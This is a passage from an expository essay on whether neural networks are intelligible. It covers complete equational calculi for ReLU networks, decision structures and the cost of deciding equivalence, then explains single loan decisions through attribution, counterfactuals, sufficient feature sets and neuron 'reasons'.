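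Complete sets of equations are uncommon even for systems that people understand well. Piedeleu and Zanasi consider it lucky to find one, and they list the case of asynchronous digital circuits, which have no shared clock, as an important open problem. Engineers build such circuits anyway. The existence of a complete set for neural networks is therefore only weak evidence that they are intelligible, since the lack of one would have been only weak evidence that they are not.

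### Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra

*Graphical Piecewise-Linear Algebra* (Boisseau and Piedeleu, 2021) introduced the older calculus. A function is piecewise-linear if flat boundaries divide its inputs into finitely many regions and the function is affine on each region. Every ReLU network computes a piecewise-linear function, because each ReLU returns either its input unchanged or zero.

In this calculus a box stands for a relation, meaning a set of allowed combinations of values, and not necessarily for a function. A diagram therefore resembles a system of equations and inequalities, and its wires have no built-in direction. The generators are:

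- copying nodes, which force all the wires attached to them to carry the same value
- adding nodes, which force the values on the left and the values on the right to have the same sum
- an amplifier for each number r, whose right-hand value is r times its left-hand value
- the constant 1
- a comparison, which requires the left-hand value to be at least as large as the right-hand one

One can also take the union of several diagrams, which allows any combination of values that at least one of them allows.

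Copying nodes, amplifiers, adding nodes and the constant are enough to draw any affine map. ReLU is the union of two small diagrams. The first requires the input to be at most zero and the output to be zero, and the second requires the input to be at least zero and the output to equal it. The diagram of a whole network is the usual drawing of its layers, with this union in place of each ReLU. Boisseau and Piedeleu also prove that adding ReLU to the affine generators is enough to build every piecewise-linear relation. The maximum function or the absolute value would also work in place of ReLU, since max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x) and ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2.

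Most of the equations come from earlier calculi in the same family. One group covers matrix arithmetic, with laws such as r(x + y) = rx + ry. Another covers linear relations, where information can flow either way along a wire, and the rest deal with the constant and the comparison. Together, these equations were already complete for polyhedra, which are regions with flat faces, but not for unions of polyhedra. To cover unions, Boisseau and Piedeleu needed only one more axiom, which they call totality and which states that every number is either at least zero or at most zero.

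Given two diagrams with the same meaning, their completeness proof first moves all the unions to the outside, so that each diagram becomes a union of polyhedra. It then collects every boundary that occurs in either diagram and uses this axiom, totality, to cut each polyhedron along all of them. Each non-empty piece of one diagram then lies inside a single piece of the other, and one can prove this from the older equations.

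### Two networks for the larger of two numbers

A short derivation in ordinary notation uses the same idea. It starts from the equation

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

Totality gives two cases. If z is at least zero, the left side is z − 0. If z is at most zero, it is 0 − (−z). Both equal z. The rest is substitution and addition:

1. Put y − x in place of z: ReLU(y − x) − ReLU(x − y) = y − x.
2. Add x + ReLU(x − y) to both sides: x + ReLU(y − x) = y + ReLU(x − y).

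The two sides describe different networks. The first starts from x and adds whatever y has in excess of it, while the second starts from y and adds the excess of x. With x = 3 and y = 5, the first gives 3 + 2 = 5 and the second gives 5 + 0 = 5. (In a strictly layered network, x cannot skip the ReLU step, but the starting equation solves this too, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).)

The derivation settles the question for every pair of numbers, which testing could never do because there are infinitely many pairs. The rewriting about rain and Tuesday did the same for every pair of statements. Gauderis and colleagues make the same point about diagrams, where redrawing one as another by the rules proves that the two processes behave alike, and such rules can also help in choosing the simpler of two equivalent diagrams.

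Boisseau and Piedeleu left equational reasoning about neural networks to future work. Their application was electronic circuits. In these circuits, a diode, which lets current through in only one direction, has the same kind of bend in its behaviour as ReLU.

### From a network to a logical formula

Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, did develop a calculus for networks. They took their model from Claude Shannon, who in 1938 turned the design of switching circuits into the rewriting of Boolean formulas. Łukasiewicz logic is a many-valued logic in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Its operations are:

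- x ⊕ y = min(1, x + y), a form of OR
- x ⊙ y = max(0, x + y − 1), a form of AND
- ¬x = 1 − x, a form of NOT

When all the values are 0 or 1, these operations are the Boolean ones. They suit ReLU networks because each is an affine map with at most one bend. For example, x ⊙ y is ReLU(x + y − 1).

Robert McNaughton proved in 1951 that such formulas can express exactly the continuous piecewise-linear functions with integer coefficients that take values between 0 and 1. ReLU networks with integer weights and with inputs and outputs between 0 and 1 compute exactly the same functions.

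To turn a network into a formula, Zhang and Bölcskei first replace each ReLU by a clipped version, σ(t), which equals t between 0 and 1, 0 below that range and 1 above it. If a neuron's input can exceed 1, they replace the neuron with several clipped ones. For example, if the input is at most 2, ReLU(t) = σ(t) + σ(t − 1).

Next they find a formula for each clipped neuron by removing one unit of weight at a time. If x has a positive weight in the affine expression f, and g = f − x, then

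σ(f) = (σ(g) ⊕ x) ⊙ σ(g + 1).

For the neuron σ(x − y), g = −y. Since y is between 0 and 1, σ(g) is 0 and σ(g + 1) is 1 − y, or ¬y. The neuron's formula is therefore (0 ⊕ x) ⊙ ¬y, which simplifies to x ⊙ ¬y. It can be read as "x but not y", and its value is the amount by which x exceeds y.

The last step is to keep these formulas in a layered graph, with each neuron's formula written in terms of the layer below. Substituting the formulas into one another would give a single long formula but lose the architecture. For example, Zhang and Bölcskei give two networks of different shapes that both compute max(0, 6x − 5). Each network's long formula joins six copies of x with ⊙, and the two formulas differ only in where the brackets are placed. The layered graph still distinguishes the two networks.

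### Rewriting the formula and reading the network back

The axioms of the logic now serve as equations between networks. Different axioms make different changes:

| Axiom | Effect on a network |
|---|---|
| x ⊕ y = y ⊕ x | Swaps two neurons in a layer |
| x ⊙ ¬x = 0 | Removes a part whose output is always zero |
| (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y = (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x | Rearranges at least three layers together |

The two networks for the larger of two numbers make a good test. When x and y lie between 0 and 1, extraction turns y + ReLU(x − y) into y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y) and x + ReLU(y − x) into x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x). Zhang and Bölcskei connect the two formulas in five steps:

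y ⊕ (x ⊙ ¬y)
= (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ y
= (y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x
= (¬¬y ⊙ ¬x) ⊕ x
= ¬(¬y ⊕ x) ⊕ x
= x ⊕ ¬(¬y ⊕ x)

The first and last steps swap the two sides of ⊕. The third inserts a double negation, and the fourth uses a law of De Morgan, which relates AND and OR through negation. The key step is the second, which applies an axiom. Both sides of the axiom equal max(x, y), so it means that the larger of x and y does not depend on their order. With x = 0.3 and y = 0.5, all six lines equal 0.5.

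The intermediate lines of the derivation need not correspond to networks. The second step requires merging the hidden layer into the output neuron, which then computes max(x, y) by itself. No clipped neuron can do that, because its output has only one slope wherever it is not flat, while max(x, y) grows with x in one region and with y in the other. The derivation ends by splitting the merged neuron into layers again.

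Reconstructing a network from its formulas is then fairly mechanical. Each neuron's formula determines a clipped affine function, whose coefficients are the weights. The identity σ(t) = ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1) converts the clipped neurons into ReLU neurons, and merging duplicates removes the extra neurons that extraction introduced. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that extracting the formulas and then reconstructing the network from them returns exactly the original network.

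The same calculus can simplify a network. In one example, a branch has the formula (¬x ⊙ y) ⊙ (x ⊙ ¬y), which could be positive only if y exceeded x and x exceeded y. Reordering gives (x ⊙ ¬x) ⊙ (y ⊙ ¬y), which reduces to 0 ⊙ 0 and then to 0, so deleting the branch doesn't change any output.

### What Zhang and Bölcskei prove

Their main theorem is that two ReLU networks compute the same function if and only if one can be turned into the other by applying the axioms finitely many times. The harder direction, proving that networks with the same function are connected in this way, uses a completeness theorem for Łukasiewicz logic that C. C. Chang proved in the 1950s. The theorem covers only non-degenerate networks, which excludes those with hidden neurons that are always zero, hidden neurons that never reach zero, duplicate neurons within a layer, or neurons whose output isn't used.

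The first version of the theorem covers integer weights, which training rarely produces. For rational weights, the logic needs additional operations that divide a truth value by a whole number, and for real weights, it needs multiplication by any number between 0 and 1. The axioms added for these operations include the rule that one can shrink a neuron's incoming weights and enlarge its outgoing weights to compensate. The theorem also requires inputs between 0 and 1, but one can rescale any bounded range to fit.

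They also prove a version for networks whose inputs can take only finitely many values, evenly spaced from 0 to 1. More networks then count as equivalent, so more axioms hold. For example, x ⊕ x = x is true when x is 0 or 1, but at x = 0.5 the left side is 1. If the only input values are 0 and 1, the axioms are those of Boolean algebra.

So the equations for ReLU networks exist and are complete. The part of claim A that contradicts this was a reasonable guess about the state of research, but it is wrong about networks.

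### Decision structures

A third approach replaces the network with a flowchart. Maximilian Schlüter and colleagues introduced typed affine decision structures in 2023. Each decision in such a structure tests which side of a flat boundary the input lies on, and each endpoint gives an affine function. The type records only the number of inputs and outputs, so that one can join only structures that fit together, and does not describe what the function is for.

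Their running example is a continuous version of XOR, the Boolean operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. A natural continuous version is |x − y|, with x and y between 0 and 1. It equals 1 at (0, 1) and (1, 0) and 0 at (0, 0) and (1, 1). The thermometer network computes |x − y| if one drops the final −1, since |x − y| = ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

To build the flowchart, one runs the network on the letters x and y instead of on numbers and splits into cases at each ReLU:

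1. Is x at least y? If so, the first ReLU returns x − y.
2. The second ReLU would then be positive only if y were greater than x, which is impossible in this case. It returns 0, and the endpoint is x − y.
3. If x is less than y, the first ReLU returns 0 and the second returns y − x, so the endpoint is y − x.

Two ReLUs could have given four endpoints, but the result needs only two. It computes exactly the same function as the network, and a person can follow it like a decision tree.

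One can also add and subtract these structures to compare networks in detail. Suppose training had produced ReLU(x − y) + 0.9 · ReLU(y − x) instead. Subtracting this from the exact version gives a flowchart that outputs 0 when x is at least y and 0.1 · (y − x) otherwise. This shows where the trained network is wrong and that its error never exceeds 0.1. A calculus of equations alone would show only that the two networks are not equal.

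### Architectures as formal theories

*Presenting Neural Networks via Coherent Functors* (Pugh, Grundy and colleagues, 2026) describes a whole architecture rather than a particular network. It uses coherent logic, in which one builds statements with "and", "or" and "there exists". A theory in this logic is a list of rules of the form "if this statement holds, then so does that one", and a model of the theory is anything that obeys all the rules.

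Their theory of an architecture contains the complete addition and multiplication tables for floating-point numbers, the finite set of numbers computers usually use to approximate the real numbers. It also contains a table for the activation function, which is the function that plays the role of ReLU in the architecture, and symbols for the weights, with no values attached. Each model of the theory assigns values to those symbols, so the models are the networks with that architecture.

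Extra equations narrow the choice. They can describe a sparse network, in which many connections are absent, by setting the weights of those connections to 0. They can also describe a convolutional network, a common design for images that applies the same small pattern of weights at every position, by setting the repeated weights equal to each other. Pugh and colleagues prove that their construction works for any finite list of such constraints.

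A coherent functor is a map between theories that preserves this logical structure. They define one that maps a theory of datasets, which are collections of inputs paired with outputs, to the theory of the architecture. Through this functor, every network yields a dataset, the table of its outputs for all possible inputs. They call producing this table inference.

Because the activation function is given as a table, it can be any function on floating-point numbers, smooth or not. Pugh and colleagues say it will seem intuitively true that a rigorous description of a machine-learning model is already a description in some formal theory. Their theorem makes this intuition precise for feed-forward networks, in which information passes through each layer only once. Because the theory is so general, the theorem doesn't simplify a network, and no rule in the theory describes what a weight does.

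They do propose interpreting an architecture's constraints as a hypothesis about the structure of the data. The equations of a convolutional network, for example, express the assumption that a useful visual pattern is useful wherever it appears in the picture. This assumption is meaningful, but it comes from the person who designed the architecture, and the values that training finds come with no such interpretation.

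### How large the descriptions become

The theorems guarantee that a derivation exists, but it may be too long to write down. In the completeness proof of Boisseau and Piedeleu, each new boundary can split every existing piece in two, so 20 boundaries could produce about a million pieces. They acknowledge that the number of cases for circuits grows exponentially with the number of diodes, and call explicit proofs about non-trivial circuits impractical.

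This growth can occur in actual networks. Let T(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) − 2 · ReLU(2x − 1). As x goes from 0 to 1, T rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying T twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles the number. Twenty applications take 40 neurons and produce 2²⁰ straight pieces, slightly more than a million. No two pieces have the same formula, so a flowchart of the network needs a separate endpoint for each. The description "apply T twenty times" is far shorter and more informative, which is a good reason to keep the layers, as Zhang and Bölcskei do.

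Rational weights can also make the formulas grow. The method multiplies each neuron's weights by a common denominator and replaces the neuron with that many integer-weight neurons, so one weight of 1/1024 turns a single neuron into 1,024. The version for real weights avoids this by treating multiplication as an operation of the logic.

Finding a derivation is a separate problem from storing it. Boolean formulas have rewriting rules that always finish and reduce equivalent formulas to the same standard form, up to the order of the terms. One can therefore derive one formula from an equivalent one by reducing both and then reversing one of the reductions. Zhang and Bölcskei know of no such rules for Łukasiewicz logic. Completeness guarantees that listing all possible derivations from the first formula will eventually produce the second, but this is infeasible for large formulas. They leave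 a better algorithm as an open problem.

### The cost of deciding equivalence

Any method for deciding whether two networks are equal without finding a derivation would also solve Boolean satisfiability, the notoriously hard problem of determining whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the formula is true.

Suppose the formula is a list of conditions, each of the form "a or not b or c", with three different variables. Give every variable a value between 0 and 1, and count "not b" as 1 − b. One can then build a ReLU network from two sums:

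- V adds up, over all conditions, ReLU(1 − s), where s is the sum of the three terms in the condition.
- D adds up, over all variables, the distance from the variable's value to 0 or 1, whichever is nearer. For a value x this is x − ReLU(2x − 1).

The network's output is ReLU(1 − V − D). If some assignment of true and false meets every condition, V and D are both 0 for that assignment, and the output is 1. If no assignment does, rounding every value to the nearer of 0 and 1 leaves at least one condition with s = 0. Undoing the rounding raises s by at most D, so V is at least 1 − D and the output is 0. The network therefore outputs 0 for all inputs between 0 and 1 exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable.

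So a fast and fully general test of equivalence would also be a fast test of satisfiability, and no fast test of satisfiability is known. This concerns the worst case. Many particular comparisons are easy, and a single input with different outputs proves two networks unequal. Practical tools also divide the problem into cases. Zhang and Bölcskei use one in a step of their construction to check whether an output always stays between 0 and 1. It splits the inputs into regions or a ReLU into its two cases, and calculates bounds on the output that let it discard many cases at once.

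The same difficulty affects ordinary Boolean circuits, which indisputably have a complete equational presentation. The difficulty is therefore no reason to say that neural networks lack one, though it is a reason to doubt that equations will be useful for large networks.

### Attention, smooth functions and rounding

Today's language models are not strictly ReLU networks. They are transformers, which use attention to set how much each word draws on every other word. Attention multiplies computed numbers together and uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. Even the product of two inputs is not piecewise-linear, because when the inputs are equal the product is x², which curves everywhere. Neither the 2021 calculus nor the Łukasiewicz calculus can express it exactly.

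Boisseau and Piedeleu point out that piecewise-linear functions can approximate smooth ones as closely as one likes over a limited range. But a derivation would then prove a fact about two approximations. The original networks might still differ slightly, and bounding that difference would require a separate argument.

A smooth activation function does not by itself prevent a description by equations. Zhang and Bölcskei describe an earlier result by Verner Vlačić and Bölcskei about networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function. These networks need far fewer equations than ReLU networks. Their only redundancies come from the identity tanh(t) = −tanh(−t) and from reordering neurons, and all these changes stay within neighbouring layers. ReLU networks, by contrast, can compute the same function with different numbers of layers. For example, ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) and ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)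 both clip x to the range from 0 to 1, but the first uses two hidden layers and the second uses one.

Notation for current architectures is also less settled than notation for simple ones. *Neural Circuit Diagrams* (2024) reports that much theoretical work still models a network as alternating linear layers and activation functions, although designs in which some data bypasses a layer have long been the norm. It also reports that common kinds of string diagram cannot easily show broadcasting, which means applying one operation across a whole array, such as to every word in a text. Tull and colleagues drew the transformer as a string diagram, but the diagram does not provide a complete set of equations. The main theorems of Pugh and colleagues cover dense, sparse and convolutional networks, but not attention.

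Rounding causes a subtler problem. All weights stored on a computer are rational numbers, so the rational version of the Łukasiewicz theorem covers them, but the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. In the usual 64-bit format, let x = −10¹⁷ and y = 1. The exact value of y − x is 10¹⁷ + 1, which the computer rounds to 10¹⁷. Then x + ReLU(y − x) evaluates to 0 and y + ReLU(x − y) to 1, so two networks that are provably equal in exact arithmetic give different answers when they run. Pugh and colleagues avoid this by writing the actual floating-point tables into their theory, but they give up the familiar laws of arithmetic. With ordinary weights and inputs the discrepancies are usually tiny, but anyone using an equation to replace one network with another would have to check them.

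### Equal functions and unknown meanings

The generators of these calculi are operations such as copying, adding and comparing. They have exact mathematical meanings, but those are not the meanings claim A is about. If the inputs to the thermometer network were instead the times on two clocks, in hours, with an alarm when the clocks differed by more than one hour, the diagram, the formula and every valid equation would stay the same, so you can't tell from them whether the inputs are temperatures or times.

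Sometimes the formula is still informative. The formula extracted from the weights of the network for |x − y| is equivalent to (x ⊙ ¬y) ⊕ (y ⊙ ¬x), or "x but not y, or y but not x", which is the textbook definition of XOR. It is easy to read because the network is tiny and a person already knows what x and y stand for. A neuron deep inside an image classifier would also have an exact formula, but its variables would be the outputs of other neurons, which would be just as obscure. Swan and colleagues' complaint that nothing constrains what a network's features represent therefore still applies despite these theorems.

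Equality is also stricter than most explanations need. Two networks trained on the same photographs from different random starting weights will almost certainly compute slightly different functions, so no sequence of valid equations can connect them, even if they recognise cats in much the same way. An equation between named quantities, such as a law relating distance, speed and time, is more useful for explanation and can even serve as a training objective, but someone has to identify the quantities first.

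In 2022, Simon Odense and Artur d'Avila Garcez proposed conditions for saying that a network encodes a piece of logic, and these conditions make the missing ingredient explicit. In outline, they require a rule for reading the network's states as situations in which each logical statement is true or false. Applying this rule to the states in which the network settles, and combining the results, must give the situations in which all of the given statements are true.

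For example, suppose two units, each either on or off, take turns copying each other. Whatever their starting state, they soon settle with both on or both off. If "on" means "it is raining" for the first unit and "the sidewalk is wet" for the second, these are exactly the situations in which "it is raining if and only if the sidewalk is wet" is true, so the network encodes that statement.

But suppose that "on" means "the sidewalk is dry" for the second unit. The network, with its stable states unchanged, now encodes "it is raining if and only if the sidewalk is dry". Both encodings meet the conditions, and no equation about the network gives a reason to prefer one over the other. Choosing between them would require finding out what turns the second unit on.

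## How and why: explaining single decisions

Even if researchers agreed on what every unit in a network stood for, a person affected by one of its outputs could still ask why the network produced it. According to claim B, a deep network allows only an explanation of how it produced the output, not why. Whether that is true depends on what "why" means, and people use the word to ask at least four different questions.

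### Five questions about one refusal

Suppose a bank lends by the rule "approve if (high income and no default) or guarantor". Let i be 1 if the applicant earns at least £45,000, c be 1 if the applicant has never defaulted on a loan, and g be 1 if someone else guarantees the loan. Each is 0 otherwise. A small ReLU network can apply the rule by computing

score = ReLU(i + c − 1) + g

and approving the loan if the score is at least 1.

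One applicant earns £30,000, has defaulted before and has no guarantor, so all three inputs are 0 and the bank refuses. A how-explanation gives the steps that led from these inputs to this output. The other four questions in the table are why-questions, about a cause, a contrast, a justification and a purpose.

| Question | Answer for this refusal |
|---|---|
| How did the network reach the output? | ReLU(0 + 0 − 1) is 0, adding g gives 0, and 0 is less than 1 |
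| What caused the output? | The low income, the default and the lack of a guarantor, together with weights that give such cases a low score |
| Why a refusal and not an approval? | The applicant has no guarantor, and would have got the loan with one |
| What justifies the refusal? | People in this position fail to repay so often that the bank would lose money by lending to them |
| What is the system for? | Limiting the bank's losses from unpaid loans |

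One answer can be right while another is wrong. If the bank's figures on repayment were false, the refusal would lose its justification, but the first three answers would still be true. A contrastive answer depends on which case the refusal is compared with. If the applicant asks why a colleague without a guarantor got a loan, the relevant differences are the colleague's higher income and clean record.

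All software has a purpose. In *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, Buijsman (2026) follows philosophers who treat a program as an artifact that people make with an intended function, so it has a standard of correctness and can have bugs. But the purpose is the same for every applicant, so it cannot explain why a particular applicant was refused.

### The same words for different questions

Writers on explainability divide these questions between "how" and "why" in different ways. Gauderis and colleagues link "why this decision" to post-hoc methods and "how the model solves the problem" to mechanisms. They hold the first to behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, and the second to explanatory faithfulness, which also requires its intermediate steps to match the model's.

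A second network for the bank computes ReLU(i + c + 2g − 1) and makes the same decisions as the first, but in a single step. The description "first check income and record together, then add the guarantor" is behaviourally faithful to both networks, but it matches the steps of only the first.

Queloz (2025), in *Explainability Through Systematicity*, draws a different distinction. A model is mechanistically opaque if people cannot follow its inner workings, and rationally opaque if they cannot tell how it derived a given output and why they should accept it. Rational opacity therefore covers one kind of "how" as well as the "why". Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, use "why" for the input features that guarantee a classification. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning*, uses "why" for questions about the world, such as why a storm happened, rather than why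 a network predicted it.

A critic who says networks give no "why" could mean any of these, and the main explanation methods work much better for some than for others.

### Attribution and causes

An attribution method answers the question of cause by giving each input feature a number for its importance to one output. An early version for images is the saliency map, which Buijsman describes as highlighting the pixels where the gradient of the network's function is steepest. A pixel's saliency score is the size of that gradient, or how fast the output would change if only that pixel changed slightly.

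For the refused applicant, the slope of the score is 1 with respect to the guarantor input and 0 with respect to the other two. Since i + c − 1 is −1, a slight increase in i or c leaves the ReLU at 0. Income and record therefore get no importance, although changing both would lead to approval.

SHAP, a popular method that shares credit using a rule from game theory, gives a different answer. Here the calculation starts from an ideal applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, and replaces these facts with the refused applicant's, one at a time. In each of the six possible orders, the replacement that turns approval into refusal gets the credit. This is the guarantor in four orders, income in one and the default in one, so their scores are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. A different starting applicant could give different scores.

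Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) note in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that classic attribution methods, including SHAP, assume a network behaves almost linearly near the input being explained. The bank's rule fits this assumption badly because income and record help only in combination, which three separate numbers cannot express.

Attribution can also fail more seriously, by producing maps that look convincing but barely depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in two ways. In one test they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorise the labels. An explanation of what a network has learned should change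 in both tests.

Plain gradients changed, and so did Grad-CAM, which highlights broad regions of an image. Guided backpropagation, known for its sharp outlines of objects, hardly changed when the upper layers became random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no training. A map that stays the same when random weights replace the learned ones cannot explain why the learned weights led to the answer "dog". Passing the tests is weaker evidence than failing them, because a map can depend on the weights and still mislead people about them.

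Philosophers also disagree about whether "cause" is the right word. A 2021 paper by Adrian Erasmus and colleagues describes the operations of a mammogram classifier's layers as causal processes. Buijsman replies that the causes are in the computer chips, while people usually want an explanation of the function the chips carry out, and a mathematical function has no causes. Its outputs still depend on its inputs, so one can ask what a different input would have produced. The disagreement makes little practical difference, because the easiest way to answer that question is to run the program.

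The same approach works for questions about training. Some facial recognition systems were much less accurate for people with darker skin. Buijsman treats this as a contrastive question, asking why the gap is so large rather than much smaller. The gap was large because the training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces, and more representative data significantly reduced it. This is a good explanation of a network's behaviour, and finding it didn't require interpreting any weights.

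### Counterfactuals and contrasts

A counterfactual explanation answers the contrastive question by describing a nearby input that would have led to a different output. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed the method in 2017 and gave the standard example. A bank tells an applicant that it refused the loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and that it would have made an offer if the income had been £45,000.

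To find such an input x′ for a model f, given the actual input x and a desired output y′, they minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the output is far from the desired one, and d is the distance between x and x′. A larger λ puts more weight on reaching the desired output, while the distance term keeps x′ close to x. The explanation does not describe the model's internals, so a bank can give it without revealing how its system works.

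Under the rule "approve if (high income and no default) or guarantor", a rise to £45,000 would not help the refused applicant, because the default would still block the loan. If distance is the number of changed answers, the nearest counterfactual is finding a guarantor. But if the bank counts finding a guarantor as 5, clearing the default as 3 and getting a raise as 1, the nearest is getting a raise and clearing the default, at a total of 4. The network is the same in both cases, so the explanation the applicant receives depends on the bank's view of which changes are easy.

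Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, give a related definition, in which a set of features is a contrastive reason if changing only those features can alter the output. The refused applicant has two minimal contrastive reasons: the guarantor alone, and income together with record. If distance is the number of features changed, the smallest contrastive reason gives the nearest counterfactual.

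Counterfactuals are useful to people who want a different decision and can make the changes described. But they do not show that £45,000 is a sensible threshold. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift also object that searching for counterfactuals in deep networks finds meaningless changes that alter the output.

### Facts that guarantee a decision

Logic-based methods look for facts about the input that were enough to settle the output. A set S of features is sufficient for the output f(x) if

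f(z) = f(x) for every input z that agrees with x on S.

A sufficient set of features is minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. A minimal sufficient set is usually called an abductive explanation. *Slice and Explain* (2026) points out that one input can have several.

The refused applicant has two:

- Low income and no guarantor. Even a clean record would not have brought approval.
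- A default and no guarantor. Even a high income would not have brought approval.

The lack of a guarantor appears in both but is not sufficient by itself, because someone with a high income and a clean record needs no guarantor.

A minimal sufficient set may not be the smallest one. For an applicant with a high income, a clean record and a guarantor, the guarantor alone is sufficient for approval, and so are the income and record together. Both sets are minimal, but the first is smaller.

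The standard procedure starts with all the features and tries to drop them one by one. For the refused applicant:

1. Drop income. The default and the lack of a guarantor still guarantee refusal, so income stays out.
2. Drop the default. The lack of a guarantor is not enough, so the default goes back in.
3. Drop the lack of a guarantor. The default is not enough, so this goes back in too.

The procedure returns "default and no guarantor". If it had tried to drop the default first, it would have returned "low income and no guarantor". Both explanations are correct, but an applicant who hears only one may misunderstand what to fix.

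*Unifying Formal Explanations* also covers a looser definition that only requires the output to stay the same with at least a given probability when the other features vary. Suppose all eight combinations of the three answers are equally likely. Three out of four applicants without a guarantor are refused, so with a threshold of 75%, "no guarantor" is a complete explanation of a refusal. The looser definition keeps explanations short, but probabilities are less predictable than guarantees, because adding a true fact about the applicant can make an explanation worse. For example, the bank approves an applicant with a high income, a clean record and no guarantor. With no features fixed, the chance of approval is 5/8, but fixing the lack of a guarantor lowers it to 1/4.

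### The cost of a guarantee

Finding these explanations can be very hard. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs, including decision diagrams, which generalise decision trees, and perceptrons, which are networks with no hidden layers. Finding an explanation counts as fast if the time needed grows at most as a fixed power of the model's size.

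| Task | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the output | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Check that a set is sufficient | Fast | Fast | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

An NP-complete problem is as hard as Boolean satisfiability, and a coNP-complete one is as hard as proving that a formula cannot be satisfied. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still. To show that a sufficient set of five features exists, one has to find five features and prove that changing the others, in any combination, cannot change the output.

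These results support the common belief that trees and linear models are easier to explain than deep networks. But they concern worst cases, and Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computational difficulty is the right measure of interpretability. Few people would find a perceptron with a million inputs easy to understand, even though it scores well in the table.

A minimal set is easier to find than the smallest one, since the dropping procedure needs only one check per feature. Each check still takes a lot of computation. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, the procedure took about six and a half hours per image on a network that classifies traffic signs. A shortcut that first merges neurons with similar behaviour reduced this to just under three hours.

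Much faster methods exist, but they test only a sample of the possible inputs. One of them, Anchors, took 0.14 seconds per traffic sign, but only 17% of its explanations were in fact sufficient. The share was 25% for handwritten digits and 3% for small colour photographs.

The networks in this research are small. Boumazouza and colleagues tested a network with 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a handwritten digit, and 20 hidden neurons. Their combined method took about 14 seconds to find minimal sets, which averaged 224 pixels. On a photograph classifier with five convolutional and two linear layers, exact methods ran out of time or memory. Their own method still worked because it calculates bounds on the output instead of exact values. It took about 32 minutes per image and ruled out an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels. The other 548 were provably sufficient but perhaps not minimal.

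The guarantees are also narrower than in the loan example. In the digit tests, the pixels outside the explanation could change by at most 0.05, so the proof does not cover an image in which they are completely different.

Even so, sufficient sets are a counterexample to the strongest form of claim B. They explain which facts determined an output, come with a proof, and follow from the network's weights. Each is a logical statement that a program provably satisfies, much like a type read as a "why".

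The statement can still be unhelpful or unjust. No one can learn what makes a digit a 7 from a list of 224 pixels. And if a bank refused everyone from one postcode, the postcode alone would be a perfect abductive explanation for each refusal. *Unifying Formal Explanations* presents sufficient reasons as showing what is enough to justify a prediction. They justify it only in the logical sense that the output follows from the facts and the model.

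### Neurons as reasons

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) interpret a neuron as a reason to believe some propositions and doubt others, with a numerical strength for each.

The method starts with a finite set of situations, such as a sample of images with their labels. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. A neuron's reasons vector r lists its activation in each situation. Given a probability b(w) for every situation w, the neuron updates the probability of a proposition A to

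b′(A) = (sum of e^r(w) · b(w) over the situations in A) / (the same sum over all situations)

so situations in which the neuron is more active become more probable. The neuron's strength for A is half the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of A have changed:

strength = ½ · ln( [b′(A) / b′(not A)] / [b(A) / b(not A)] )

A positive strength counts for the proposition, and a negative one counts against it.

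The bank's hidden neuron, ReLU(i + c − 1), is a convenient test. The situations are the eight possible kinds of applicant, all equally likely. The neuron's activation is 1 for the two kinds with a high income and no default, and 0 for the other six. The odds of "high income and no default" therefore rise from 2 : 6 to 2e : 6, a factor of e, which gives a strength of 0.5. The strength is 0.31 for "high income" alone, 0.26 for "the bank approves", and 0 for "has a guarantor". These strengths are a fair description of what the neuron does, and they show that one neuron can support several propositions to different degrees.

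Hornischer and Leitgeb handle groups of neurons by adding the vectors. They tested the method on LeNet, a classic network for recognising handwritten digits, using 1,024 images. As hoped, each output neuron strongly favoured its own digit, and most of the strength was in the later layers.

They then changed the activations to test whether the interpretation was predictive. In one layer, they took the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against the correct digit and pushed their activations far in the opposite direction. This changed the network's answer every time for nine of the ten digits. Steering the network towards a particular wrong digit was harder and succeeded roughly 60% of the time for most digits. When they trained a network to have stronger reasons, the success rate rose to between 60% and 80% for all ten. That network was also more accurate than an ordinary one under deliberately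 misleading noise, at 78.6% against 69.9% for a moderate noise level.

In a further test, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing the five neurons that most favoured the model's answer, and neutralising the five that most opposed it, reversed the answer in 97.9% of positive cases and 98.6% of negative ones. The changes were large, and these neurons were in the last layer, where a close connection with the answer is least surprising. Hornischer and Leitgeb acknowledge that they chose breadth over depth and have yet to test larger models and harder tasks.

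The word "reason" calls for caution here, because people have to supply the propositions and the strengths depend on the sample of situations. If everyone in the sample with a certain postcode had also defaulted, a neuron that responds only to that postcode would count as a strong reason to believe that an applicant will default. More importantly, a reason to believe something about an applicant justifies refusing the loan only if the bank also has a policy connecting that belief to a refusal, and a defence of that policy.

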